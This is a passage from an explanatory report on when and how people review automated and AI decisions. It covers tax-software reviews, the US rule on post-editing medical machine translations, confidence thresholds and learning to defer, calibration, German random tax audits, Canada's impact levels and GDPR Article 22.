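TurboTax, its main rival, sells the review as part of a bundle. Customers who prepare their own returns get an automated scan for errors. Money Crashers' *TurboTax Review* lists the price of this option as $0, $79 or $139, depending on the return. Customers who choose Expert Assist, at a list price of $89 to $209, also get unlimited advice and a final review by a tax expert. Users of the desktop program can pay $60 for an expert's advice on one return. Some automated investment services similarly offer a human adviser to customers who pay a higher fee or keep a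 larger balance, but the adviser usually discusses the overall plan and doesn't approve each trade.

Tax software mostly applies fixed rules to what the customer types in, though both companies have added AI assistants. Many of the errors a tax professional finds will therefore be the customer's own. Reviewing a tax return is therefore an imperfect comparison with reviewing an AI's decision, but the buyer likewise has to guess whether an output they can't fully judge contains a mistake.

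There is little evidence about who buys these reviews. Money Crashers reports that H&R Block's professionals prepared 11.3 million American returns in the year to June 2026, while customers prepared 3.6 million using its paid online versions. Many people evidently pay for human help with their taxes, but these totals don't show whether those who add a review are the ones who need it.

H&R Block recommends the review to people who have married, moved, changed jobs or had a baby. Customers can easily tell whether any of these apply to them, and these changes are probably related to the risk of an error. It is harder to work out whether the review is worth $65. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors and an average error costs $1,000 (both invented figures), the review is worth buying when the chance of an error is above about 11%, but few people know whether their own chance is 3% or 15%.

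### The case for letting people choose

Suppose 1,000 people use the software. A hundred of them have complicated returns with a 20% chance of an error, and the other 900 have simple returns with a 2% chance. Again, a review costs $65 and catches 60% of errors, and each error costs $1,000.

| Who gets the review | Total cost | Errors prevented | Savings minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 with complicated returns | $6,500 | 12 | $5,500 gain |
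| A random 100 | $6,500 | About 2.3 | $4,220 loss |
| All 1,000 | $65,000 | About 22.8 | $42,200 loss |

Mandatory review prevents the most errors, but it costs about $2,850 for each $1,000 error it prevents. Optional review does much better if the people who buy it have complicated returns. They know things the company doesn't, such as a house sale they haven't entered yet, so letting them choose can direct review to the complicated returns without a written rule. If people choose based on how anxious or rich they are, optional review can also lose money, though much less than mandatory review.

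Compulsory review would also make the cheapest service more expensive. H&R Block says that about 52% of filers qualify for its free version. If each of those returns needed a $75 review, the company would have to charge for it, raise other prices or stop offering the free version. Some customers might fill in the forms by hand, without the software's automatic checks. Others would wait three days to claim a refund they could have claimed the same evening.

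Someone who would rather keep $75 than insure against a small risk of losing a few hundred dollars isn't making a mistake. People decide for themselves whether to hire a lawyer to read a lease or a mechanic to inspect a used car. If they understand the risk and the loss would be theirs, a law that forces them to pay for the check replaces their judgement about their own money with somebody else's.

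How well customers understand the risk depends partly on what the seller tells them. TurboTax promises that its calculations are "100% accurate" even for people who prepare their own returns. If a calculation error leads to a penalty, the company pays the penalty and interest, but the customer still owes any extra tax. H&R Block's guarantees exclude mistakes caused by incomplete or inaccurate information from the customer. A customer who sees only the promise of accuracy could reasonably conclude that a human reviewer would find no mistakes.

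The seller can also make one choice easier than another. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring H&R Block to pay $7 million over charges that it advertised free filing deceptively. The commission also alleged that the company made customers who wanted to move to a cheaper version contact customer service and then restart their return. Since the 2026 tax season, the order has required the company to let customers who upgraded go back to where they were before upgrading. The case concerned software versions, not human review, but a company could sell reviews in the same way.

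### When the option became a duty

People who need a translation can similarly choose between using raw machine output and paying a human translator to correct it, which is called post-editing. American health care providers once had this choice for all texts. In 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring post-editing for critical texts, as covered in Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, and it issued the final rule in May 2024.

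The eCFR rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* applies to health programmes that receive federal money, among others. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A surgical consent form meets all three conditions, while a cafeteria menu that doesn't list allergens may meet none.

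The provider has to supply language help for free, so it can't charge patients extra for a human check. Under the rule, the provider also can't choose whether a translation is checked, though patients may still decline the help.

The Section 1557 rule also allows some machine translations to be used before a person checks them. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to providers from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives the example of an emergency medical technician who has no other way to talk to a patient. The technician may use machine translation immediately, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. For texts that don't need a review, the letter says providers should warn patients about possible errors. *Section 1557 Checklist* (2025), from the language services company MasterWord, describes two standard labels,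 "bilingually reviewed translation" and "unedited machine translation". A label like the second warns patients to be careful but doesn't show which sentences are wrong.

The translation requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026, after a court case and a change of government. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only insofar as they extended protection against sex discrimination to gender identity. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't list the translation section among those affected. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination based on national origin, among others.

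Elsewhere, federal policy has moved towards unchecked translation. Nextgov/FCW's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reports that, after President Trump's order declaring English the official language, the Justice Department told agencies in a July 2025 memo to consider which services they could offer only in English and to use AI for the translations they still needed. One purpose was to save money, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* notes that the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and don't change what recipients of federal funds must do. A county hospital that receives federal funds therefore still has to have a person check a translated consent form.

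The rules for spoken translation are less settled than those for written translation. According to Mondaq, providers must offer a qualified interpreter when the law requires interpreting, but the framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI. When software interprets a conversation, the patient hears the words before anyone can review them, whereas a translator can correct a consent form before anyone signs it.

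Mandatory checking may have left some patients without a translation. The rule requires "reasonable steps", and a hospital with a fixed budget may translate fewer leaflets if it has to pay a translator to check each one. A patient who speaks a rare language may be better off with rough discharge instructions tonight than with accurate ones days later. The emergency exception covers part of this problem, but not leaflets that go untranslated because the check costs too much.

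### When choice stops protecting people

Optional review works badly when the user can't see the error. A patient who reads only Vietnamese can't compare a translated prescription label with the English original, so "once a week" instead of "once a day" looks like an ordinary instruction. That patient has no reason to request a review, even a free one. The bank's customers are in a better position, because they know that their card has stopped working and whether they were the ones using it. Patients whose insurer refuses a treatment can see the refusal, but they may not know the plan's rules and often depend on a doctor to tell them that it looks wrong.

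Tax errors can stay hidden for years. Someone who misses a deduction gets a smaller refund and no notice of the mistake. TurboTax guarantees the largest refund, but to claim on the guarantee, a customer has to get a better result from another method by filing an amended return. By then the customer has found the mistake without the company's help, and the guarantee refunds only the price of the software. Even so, a person who worries about a missed deduction can buy a review, whereas the Vietnamese-speaking patient has no reason to consider one.

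The argument from free choice is also much weaker when one party chooses and another bears the loss. A tax customer who declines a review mostly risks their own money. A hospital that skips post-editing of machine translations saves the translator's fee, but the patient bears the risk of a wrong dose. An insurer can gain from its errors. Suppose it wrongly denies treatments costing $1,000 each, patients appeal 11.5% of those denials, and every appeal succeeds. On average, the insurer keeps $885 per wrong denial. This doesn't show that insurers deny care on purpose, and an untreated patient may cost them more later, but an insurer in that position has little financial reason to pay for more careful checking.

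A regulator could leave review optional and fine the insurer for its mistakes instead, but with so few appeals the fine would have to be large. To cancel an average gain of $885 when only 11.5% of wrong denials are discovered, the insurer would have to pay about $7,700 for each successful appeal, on top of the treatment. If people appealed half of the wrong denials, $1,000 would be enough. Fines are therefore least practical where errors are hardest to see, and review before the decision takes effect makes more sense there. Several US states now require that a clinician make certain insurance denials.

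Competition protects people only if they can switch providers and can tell which one is better. Tax customers can switch fairly easily, since H&R Block says it can import a TurboTax return in as little as two minutes. People accused by Australia's Robodebt scheme or Michigan's MiDAS system had no other benefit office to go to. Emergency room patients don't choose a hospital based on its translation policy.

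Medicare Advantage members can choose their insurer, but published denial rates can mislead them because some insurers receive far more requests per member than others. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance denied 4.2%. But Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth received 1.0, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Centene, with 2.9 requests per member and a 12.3% denial rate, issued about 36. The federal data also don't show which treatments each insurer denied, so a person with cancer can't look up how a plan treats requests for chemotherapy.

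When human review costs extra, the poorest people can end up without it. H&R Block's free version handles returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Its users get no live help, and they pay $10 more than Deluxe customers to add a human review. A $500 mistake is smaller than many business owners' errors, but it may be a family's rent money. Because some people don't have the $75 for a review, willingness to pay is a poor measure of need.

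That is a better argument for paying for the review than for requiring it. A voucher would let low-income filers have a complicated return checked without adding three days and $75 to every simple one. A voucher would have worked less well for translation. According to the civil rights office's letter, limited English is more common among people with lower incomes, so many patients could not have afforded a paid check. Even with a voucher, patients would have had to suspect an error in a text they had no means of checking. The hospital can have the translation compared with the original before the patient sees either, and the 2024 rule places the duty on the hospital.

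## Can review be required for some outputs and not others?

The American translation rule requires a person to check a surgical consent form but not a simple cafeteria menu. This is selective review, which is mandatory only for the outputs the rule covers. A hospital can sort its texts by purpose. A bank whose software proposes 10,000 freezes has no such obvious way to tell which ones need a second look, so it usually uses the software to help sort them. Reviewers won't see a wrong freeze if the sorting misses it.

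### From a score to a reviewer's queue

The software gives each recommendation a score, such as a 97% chance that the freeze is right. A freeze that scores below the bank's threshold waits in a queue until a reviewer approves or rejects it, and any other freeze takes effect at once. Raising the threshold lengthens the queue.

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the standard rule for setting the threshold for classifiers that can decline to answer. According to *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the rule is to hand over a case whenever the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from handing it over. Suppose a payment is either honest or fraudulent, and the loss from a handover is a fifth of the loss from a mistake. Then the classifier should answer only if one of the two is more than 80% likely, as *Classification with Rejection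 Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works out. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If the loss from a handover is more than half the loss from a mistake, the classifier should never hand anything over, because even a coin toss is right half the time.

Chow's handover has a fixed cost, but the bank's reviewer misses some errors and introduces others. The bank can allow for this by applying the expected-loss rule to each freeze separately. With p now meaning the chance that this particular freeze is wrong, review pays when

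p > (c/L + f) ÷ (d + f)

With the bank's usual reviewer and L at $1,000, the cut-off is again 1.49%, so the bank should send every freeze that scores below 98.51% to review. For a perfect reviewer, the cut-off would be c/L, or 0.4%, which is Chow's rule. Because a weaker reviewer raises the cut-off, that reviewer should get fewer cases.

The bank may not have enough reviewers for every case the formula picks. Lonkar therefore adds a cap on the share of documents that people review, alongside the limits on critical errors. The organisation chooses a threshold using one set of documents, tests it on another, and may not relax it after seeing the results. If no threshold satisfies every limit, the software doesn't qualify to process documents on its own. The design is theoretical, and Lonkar hasn't measured how a real system or real reviewers would perform under it.

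### Learning which cases the person handles better

A threshold on the model's score doesn't account for what the reviewer is good at. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on cases where the model's confidence is low, so it may be better to give them other cases.

In another example with invented figures, one freeze has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the evidence is a string of transfers that puzzles everybody, and reviewers catch only 10% of such errors. A second freeze has a 4% chance of being wrong, but reviewers catch 90% of such errors because a phone call to an employer usually settles the matter. After the costs of review and of wrong overrides, reviewing the first freeze gains $1.50 on average, while reviewing the second gains $27.20. A queue sorted by confidence would put the first freeze ahead, even though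 reviewing it gains less.

*Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced a method for this problem called learning to defer. Designers train the software on past cases that include both the person's decisions and the right answers. The loss for each case is the error of whichever one decides it, plus a fixed penalty if the software defers to the person. Training reduces the total loss, so the software learns how to classify cases and when the person would do better. If the person were equally good at every case, the method would reduce to Chow's rule.

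In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag use a classifier to give answers and a rejector to decide whether the classifier or the expert should answer. They expected the largest gains where data are scarce or the model is small, because the classifier can focus on the cases where the expert is weak. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) summarises later attempts to learn from fewer examples and to estimate more reliably when the expert would be right.

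A classifier that has learned to leave some cases to reviewers may do badly on those cases if it has to decide them itself, such as in a week when half the bank's reviewers are ill. The method also needs a long record of the reviewers' decisions, but reviewers tire, improve and leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the problem of experts who change over time. And if the software and the reviewers are biased against the same group, passing cases between them won't remove the bias.

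Even a simple confidence rule can help, though. In the fact-checking experiment, using GPT-4o's answers for statements where its confidence was high gave better results than having people decide every statement, and left people less work.

### Calibration

A threshold of 98.51% makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 98% of outputs that score 98% are right, and likewise for every other score. Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also warns against using the rule with confidence scores estimated from data.

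Suppose the bank's software scores a group of freezes at 99.5%, but only 95% of them are right. They all skip the review queue, although reviewing them would have saved an average of $21.25 each.

Lonkar recommends measuring calibration with the Brier score and the expected calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the result, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the expected calibration error, the bank groups outputs into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its band. If half the outputs score 99% and 96% of those are right, and the other half score 90% and 91% of those are right, the gaps are 3 points and 1 point, and the calibration error is 2 points.

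A well-calibrated score can still be useless for sorting. If the software gives all 10,000 freezes a score of 98% and 9,800 of them are right, the calibration error is zero, but the bank can't use the score to choose which freezes to review. The average can also hide poor results for one group. Perhaps 9,000 of the freezes are on ordinary accounts and 99% of them are right, while 1,000 are on seasonal workers' accounts and only 89% are right. The total is still 9,800. For this reason, Lonkar wants separate calibration results for each category of document and each level of importance. The score must also refer to the right thing, because software can read every digit in an amount with high confidence and still put a credit in the debit column.

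If the scores are all too high but in the right order, the bank can correct for this by moving the threshold, once it has a sample of checked outputs. It may also need different thresholds for different groups. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts that researchers led by Giorgio Fumera proposed something similar for poorly estimated probabilities. But no threshold can fix scores that are in the wrong order. A stricter threshold never leaves the software with more cases, but it doesn't necessarily lower the error rate among those that remain.

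### Ten thousand freezes, two hundred errors

Suppose 200 of the bank's 10,000 freezes are wrong, and the bank sends the least certain 1,000 to reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they see. If those 1,000 contain 70% of the errors, the reviewers see 140 and catch 84. Reviewing all 10,000 would catch 120 but take ten times the work.

But software can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. If the least certain tenth of outputs contains only 20% of the 200 errors, reviewers see 40 errors and catch 24, and the other 176 take effect. The table also includes the bank's other figures: each review costs $4, each error costs $1,000, and reviewers wrongly override 0.5% of correct freezes.

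| | Queue holds 70% of errors | Queue holds 20% of errors | Everything reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors caught | 84 | 24 | 120 |
| Correct freezes spoiled | About 4 | About 5 | 49 |
| Errors at the end | About 120 | About 181 | 129 |
| Saving after the cost of review | $75,700 | $15,200 | $31,000 |

When the scores separate errors from correct freezes well, reviewing a tenth of the freezes leaves fewer errors than reviewing all of them. The remaining 9,000 contain only 60 errors, so reviewing them would catch 36 but spoil about 45 correct freezes. When the scores separate them badly, the remaining 9,000 contain 160 errors. That rate of 1.78% is above the 1.49% cut-off, so the bank would do better to review everything.

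The bank can easily misinterpret the number of freezes its reviewers change. They would change about 88 of the 1,000 freezes if the scores sorted well, but only about 29 if the scores sorted badly. A manager might take the lower figure as a sign that the software was doing well.

The catch rate may not stay at 60% either. In the well-sorted queue, one freeze in seven is wrong instead of one in 50, which should make reviewers less likely to overlook errors. But these cases were hard for the software and may be hard for the reviewers too. Even if reviewers caught only 30% of the errors in that queue, the bank would save $33,700, slightly more than by reviewing everything at a 60% catch rate.

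### One threshold, very different queues

An organisation that copies another's threshold can end up with a very different review queue. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight ways of setting up the task, such as with or without worked examples in the prompt. All eight matched human coders' labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time.

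Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each set-up, sending any output with a score below 0.99 to a person. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Under the default set-up, 36.0% of the outputs went to review. Of the rest, 83.6% matched the human labels, compared with 69.6% of all outputs, so the reviewed outputs included about 65% of the mismatches. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, only 0.9% of the outputs went to review, and nearly all the mismatches went unreviewed.

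The score was the highest probability that the model gave to any topic at one selected point in its output. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer, so the score might have had little to do with the answer. Yorke therefore doesn't conclude that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an office with a rule to review everything below 0.99 could follow the rule and review almost nothing. Yorke also examined 37 British and European Union policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but don't consistently cover how outputs get to reviewers.

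Another option is to run several set-ups and have people review the questions where the set-ups disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have sent 291 of 1,199 questions for review, but those included only about half of the questions that the default set-up labelled differently from the human coders. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Some of those questions covered two topics, so the model's label may have been defensible. But all eight set-ups used the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The study covers one task and an old model, so the shares could be quite different for other systems, and no reviewers took part.

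### Telling the reviewer where to look

A queue can show reviewers which case to open and what to check in it. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated both for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which could exceed a billion dollars a year for some. To reduce errors, a state can have an experienced worker check selected cases before the money goes out.

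The simulation used federal records of payment errors. It trained a risk model on cases from 2022 and 2023 and tested three ways of directing reviewers on cases from 2024. The last column shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% could get below that level.

| Method | What the reviewer does | Assumed time and success | Below 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Searches chosen parts of the riskiest cases | 10 minutes per part, 50% chance of fixing its errors | 25 |
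| AI flags | Checks a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a pay stub | 5 minutes per flag, 80% chance of fixing a real error | 19 |
| Both | Checks flags in the riskiest cases first, then searches cases without flags | The same for each kind of check | 26 |

Where both methods reached the target, using risk scores alone took a median of about seven times as much reviewer time as combining them with AI flags. Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. The ratio fell to 2.8 when ordinary searches had an 80% chance of success, and to 4.2 when checking a flag took ten minutes. It was still 3.0 when the risk scores identified exactly which cases contained an error, because the reviewer still had to find the error.

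AI flags did worst on their own because Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI couldn't detect information missing from the file, such as an applicant's unreported job. Flags can also distract reviewers from other errors. In the main version of the combined method, reviewers checked the flags in a case but didn't search the rest of it. This is partly why the District of Columbia narrowly missed the target, which it reached in another version that let reviewers search further.

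No AI read a real case file in this study. Chohlas-Wood assumed that an AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be real. In the simulation, false flags took up reviewers' time but never led them to make a correct payment wrong. The simulation also left out delays for families waiting for food aid. A state would need to run a pilot to find out whether any of the sevenfold saving is real.

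### Four ways to choose

| Trigger | What the bank would review | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | The freezes with the lowest scores | Errors that the software is confident about |
| Size of the stakes | Freezes on wage accounts and large balances | Small errors, even if there are thousands |
| Direction of the decision | Freezes, but not payments the software lets through | Every payment wrongly released to a thief |
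| Random sampling | One freeze in 50, drawn by lot | Most errors, because nobody sees the other 49 |

Choosing which outputs to review by their stakes puts reviewers where an error would do the most harm, and it works even if the confidence scores are poor. But many small errors can add up to great harm. Robodebt's wrongful debts were modest on average, so a rule that sent only large debts for review might have left most of them unchecked.

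The rule can also fail if it relies on the output that needs checking. If software misreads an invoice for 12,500.00 as 1,250.00, a rule that sends every invoice above 10,000 to a person will miss it. The same thing could have happened with Yorke's questions about public lands. The eight set-ups gave them 480 labels, and 440 differed from the human coders' label, with the model most often choosing international affairs instead. An office that reviewed everything labelled "public lands" would have missed nearly all of these questions. The bank should therefore take the account type from its own customer records.

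Reviewing only one kind of decision makes sense when mistakes of that kind are much worse, which is the idea behind laws that require a clinician to review insurance refusals but not approvals. It can also influence the decisions. If only refusals need review, an overworked office can shorten its queue by setting the software to approve more. Whether that helps or harms people depends on what the software is approving.

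The bank could combine the triggers by reviewing all freezes on wage accounts, the least certain of the other freezes, and a random sample of the rest.

### Why some of the sample has to be random

Random sampling is a poor way to catch errors. Reviewing a random tenth of the bank's freezes would catch about 12 of the 200. But the bank needs a random sample to learn how many errors are in the outputs nobody reviews. Corrections in the queue come from cases the rule picked because they were unusual, and complaints come only from people who notice an error and object. Lonkar similarly argues that, in monitoring, a change in the mix of documents can be a sign of a problem, but only checking a sample against the right answers can show the current error rate.

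Suppose the bank picks 400 freezes at random from the 9,000 that skipped the queue and has an expert audit each one. On average, the expert would find about 3 errors if the scores sort well and about 7 if they sort badly, a difference that chance could easily hide. In a sample of 1,500, the expert would find about 10 or about 27, which are hard to confuse. The bank can build up that sample over several months, as long as the software and the customers stay much the same.

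The audit has to be more accurate than an ordinary review. If the bank's usual reviewers checked the 1,500 freezes in the well-sorted case, they would catch about 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly reject about 7 correct freezes. Fewer than half of the 13 errors they reported would be real.

A large sample can also contain less information than it seems to. If one faulty update caused hundreds of the freezes, those freezes are mostly evidence about that update. The bank may audit wage accounts more heavily, but then it has to correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. If it audits one in 10 wage accounts and one in 100 others, each error it finds in a wage account represents about 10, and each error elsewhere represents about 100.

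SNAP has a sample of this kind. Every month, each state draws households at random, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new evidence. This takes far more work than a five-minute check, but it can uncover a job that the applicant never reported. Chohlas-Wood used these audits to train the risk model and to estimate how many errors reviewers would fix.

### Random checks in German tax offices

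German law requires officials to review some randomly selected cases when tax assessment is automated. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* discusses fully automated assessment, which German tax offices have been able to use since January 2017, with a risk-management system that picks out returns for an official to check. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, which appears in English in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* (2021), sets four minimum conditions for such a system. Officials must comprehensively review enough randomly selected cases, review the cases the system picks out, and be able to select others themselves. Regular checks must establish whether the system is achieving its aims. The authorities may not publish details that could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation.

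The system's filter looks for signs of lost tax revenue, such as a new kind of claim or a figure very different from last year's. If it finds none, the computer can issue the assessment without an official reading the return. Otherwise it lists points to check, and officials are normally supposed to deal only with those. Full automation covered 12.9% of income tax assessments in 2022 and 16.7% in 2024, according to the federal government's answers to parliamentary questions in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). In Baden-Württemberg the share was 18% in 2025. The state's finance ministry said in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) that the system there doesn't use AI, but an AI filter would need the same kind of check.

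A filter that looks for lost revenue isn't designed to find people who pay too much because they forgot a deduction. It can also make the same mistake many times. When parliament was considering the law, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warned in *Einsatz von Risikomanagement-Systemen im Vollzug des Steuerrechts* that a systematic bias could affect taxpayers across a whole state or tax year. Fully checking randomly selected returns could reveal both problems.

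However, officials have to do the check properly. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year. It selected 3% of them at random for checking, and 2% from the 2018 tax year. The state's court of audit examined 488 randomly selected assessments (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). In 60% of them, officials had made errors or hadn't looked into the facts sufficiently. They had made enquiries in only one case in five, and the auditors saw no sign that officials checked these returns more thoroughly than others. The state lost a net €175,000 in tax on these assessments.

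The poor checks also affected the filter. The national working groups that adjust it relied mostly on results from random cases, so they couldn't be sure their data were reliable. If the filter and the official checking the random sample both miss a false claim, the return goes into the statistics as correct.

The auditors asked for written standards that would require officials to check every random case in full, with supporting documents, and to record their reasoning. The tax administration replied that officials had handled most of the cases before it trained them in random checks, and that results were already improving. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar weaknesses. Bavaria's finance ministry decided against creating special quality teams and instead covered the subject at a managers' meeting and in training courses. Bavaria's court of audit (ORH) accepted in *Risikomanagement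 bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) that this largely dealt with its concerns, but neither side reported a new measurement of how thoroughly officials checked random cases.

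## Where do general laws require a person to decide?

German law requires officials to check some tax returns comprehensively, but the auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate found that many of the checks were poor. Lawmakers have to settle which decisions need a person before they consider how well people review them. General laws, which cover many kinds of decision, use very different tests to determine when a person is needed.

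| Rule | What triggers it | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive for federal departments | A high score for risk and impact | Make the final decision |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | A legal or similarly significant effect | Take part in the decision, unless an exception applies |
| Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act | A decision that leaves officials a choice | Make that choice |
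| The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant effect, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Usually, review the decision if someone asks |
| California's rules on automated decisions | A significant decision without human involvement | Usually, hear an appeal or handle the cases of people who opt out |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | A listed high-risk use | Oversee the system, and confirm biometric matches in pairs |
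| US federal rules on high-impact AI | AI as a main basis for decisions on rights or safety | Oversee the system in a suitable way |

Only the Canadian rule scores each system on how long its effects last and how hard they are to undo. Most of the others depend on stakes more roughly, and the German rule depends on neither stakes nor reversibility.

### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments and places each automated system at one of four levels. In the version that applied until June 2025, the effects of a decision were often reversible and brief at Level I, and likely to be reversible and short-term at Level II. Level III effects could be difficult to reverse and ongoing, and Level IV effects were often "irreversible and perpetual". Systems at Levels I and II could decide without direct human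 involvement. At Levels III and IV, people had to step in at specific points, and a person had to make the final decision.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and it still appears to require a person to make the final decision. The draft amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), keeps this requirement for Levels III and IV and adds a requirement that people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main changes that took effect, and none concerns who decides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal survey, describes the requirement as current, although it cites the 2023 text.

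Under the draft, a Level I or II system may still decide alone, but staff take part in quality assurance and can override it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. This would help engineers learn about mistakes that reviewers keep correcting.

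Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies even when an officer takes the final step. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation during the decision, such as the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. It doesn't cover systems that only perform calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. The distinction can be hard to draw, as it is for Australia's Robodebt scheme, which spread a year's income over 26 fortnights. The averaging was simple arithmetic, but treating the result as what someone earned each fortnight replaced a judgement about evidence. On that reading, the directive would have covered Robodebt.

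The directive does not cover some large institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. It also does not cover private companies, such as the bank in the running example. A federal benefit office that used similar software to suspend payments would have to follow it.

### How the Canadian score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that a department fills in before building a system. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, 26% to 50% means Level II, 51% to 75% means Level III, and anything higher means Level IV.

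Suppose the benefit office's software scores 90 points. That is 53%, or Level III, so a person must make every final decision. But the questionnaire also has 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, on topics such as consultation, data quality, appeals and privacy. If the office earns at least 62 of those points (80%), it deducts 15% from its risk score. The 90 points become 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where it may make final decisions without human involvement.

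The deduction has this effect on any raw score from 86 to 99. It can also move a system from Level IV to Level III, but a person must still make the final decision at Level III.

The same official page says that carrying out mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This seems to contradict the deduction, but it probably refers to the duties that the directive prescribes for a level once the questionnaire has set it, such as outside review of the system and staff training. A department that performs those duties would still have to complete a new assessment with updated information to get a lower level, and its mitigation answers in that assessment could trigger the deduction.

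Published assessments are consistent with this reading but don't include a clear case of the deduction changing a level. An immigration tool described by Canada's immigration department (IRCC, 2023) had a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. Its final score was also 52 (Level II), so it got no deduction. Two sets of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that ranks benefit recalculations also show no deduction. One tool scored 30 (Level I) and the other scored 27 (Level II). Raw scores aren't comparable across versions of the questionnaire because the maximum has changed; it was 126 in one earlier version. A score of 27 would be Level I if the maximum were either 126 or 169, so that assessment presumably used a different scale.

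The deduction makes sense where the mitigation reduces the expected loss. An appeal process that restores a benefit within a day makes an error less harmful, and better data makes errors less likely. But a department also earns points for consulting people and protecting their privacy, and neither makes it easier to undo a wrongful suspension. Two offices could run equally harmful systems, and only the one with fewer mitigation points would have to have a person make the final decision.

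The weights also limit how much stakes and reversibility affect the score. The 20 questions about impact, which include duration and reversibility, are worth 52 points, the one about the type of decision is worth 8, and those about data are worth 55. A system with the maximum for impact and decision type but no other points would score 60, or 36%, which would put it at Level II, where it could decide without a person. Real systems with such grave effects would score points in other areas too, but they would need 26 more to reach Level III. A system with no points for impact or decision type could score up to 109, or 64%, and a person would then have to make the final decision.

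When officials don't know the answer to a question, the instructions tell them to choose the option with the lowest score. An office that doesn't know how long people wait to get a suspended benefit back could therefore get a lower risk score than one that knows the wait is long. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers.

A level also applies to the whole system, even though the effects of its decisions may differ greatly. A suspended payment may only inconvenience one family but cause another to lose its home. A department can reduce this problem by automating only the safer outcome. The Government of Canada's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes software that sorts work permit applications and gives routine ones a positive finding on eligibility. A mistake in the automated part can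 therefore wrongly help an applicant but can't wrongly turn one away.

### Significant effects under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, according to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD).

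An organisation may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can explain their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

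Article 22 of the GDPR requires human involvement by default, but its contract and consent exceptions make review optional. A lender that relies on consent can let software refuse a loan and have a person review the refusal only if the applicant objects, but many people with a good case never do.

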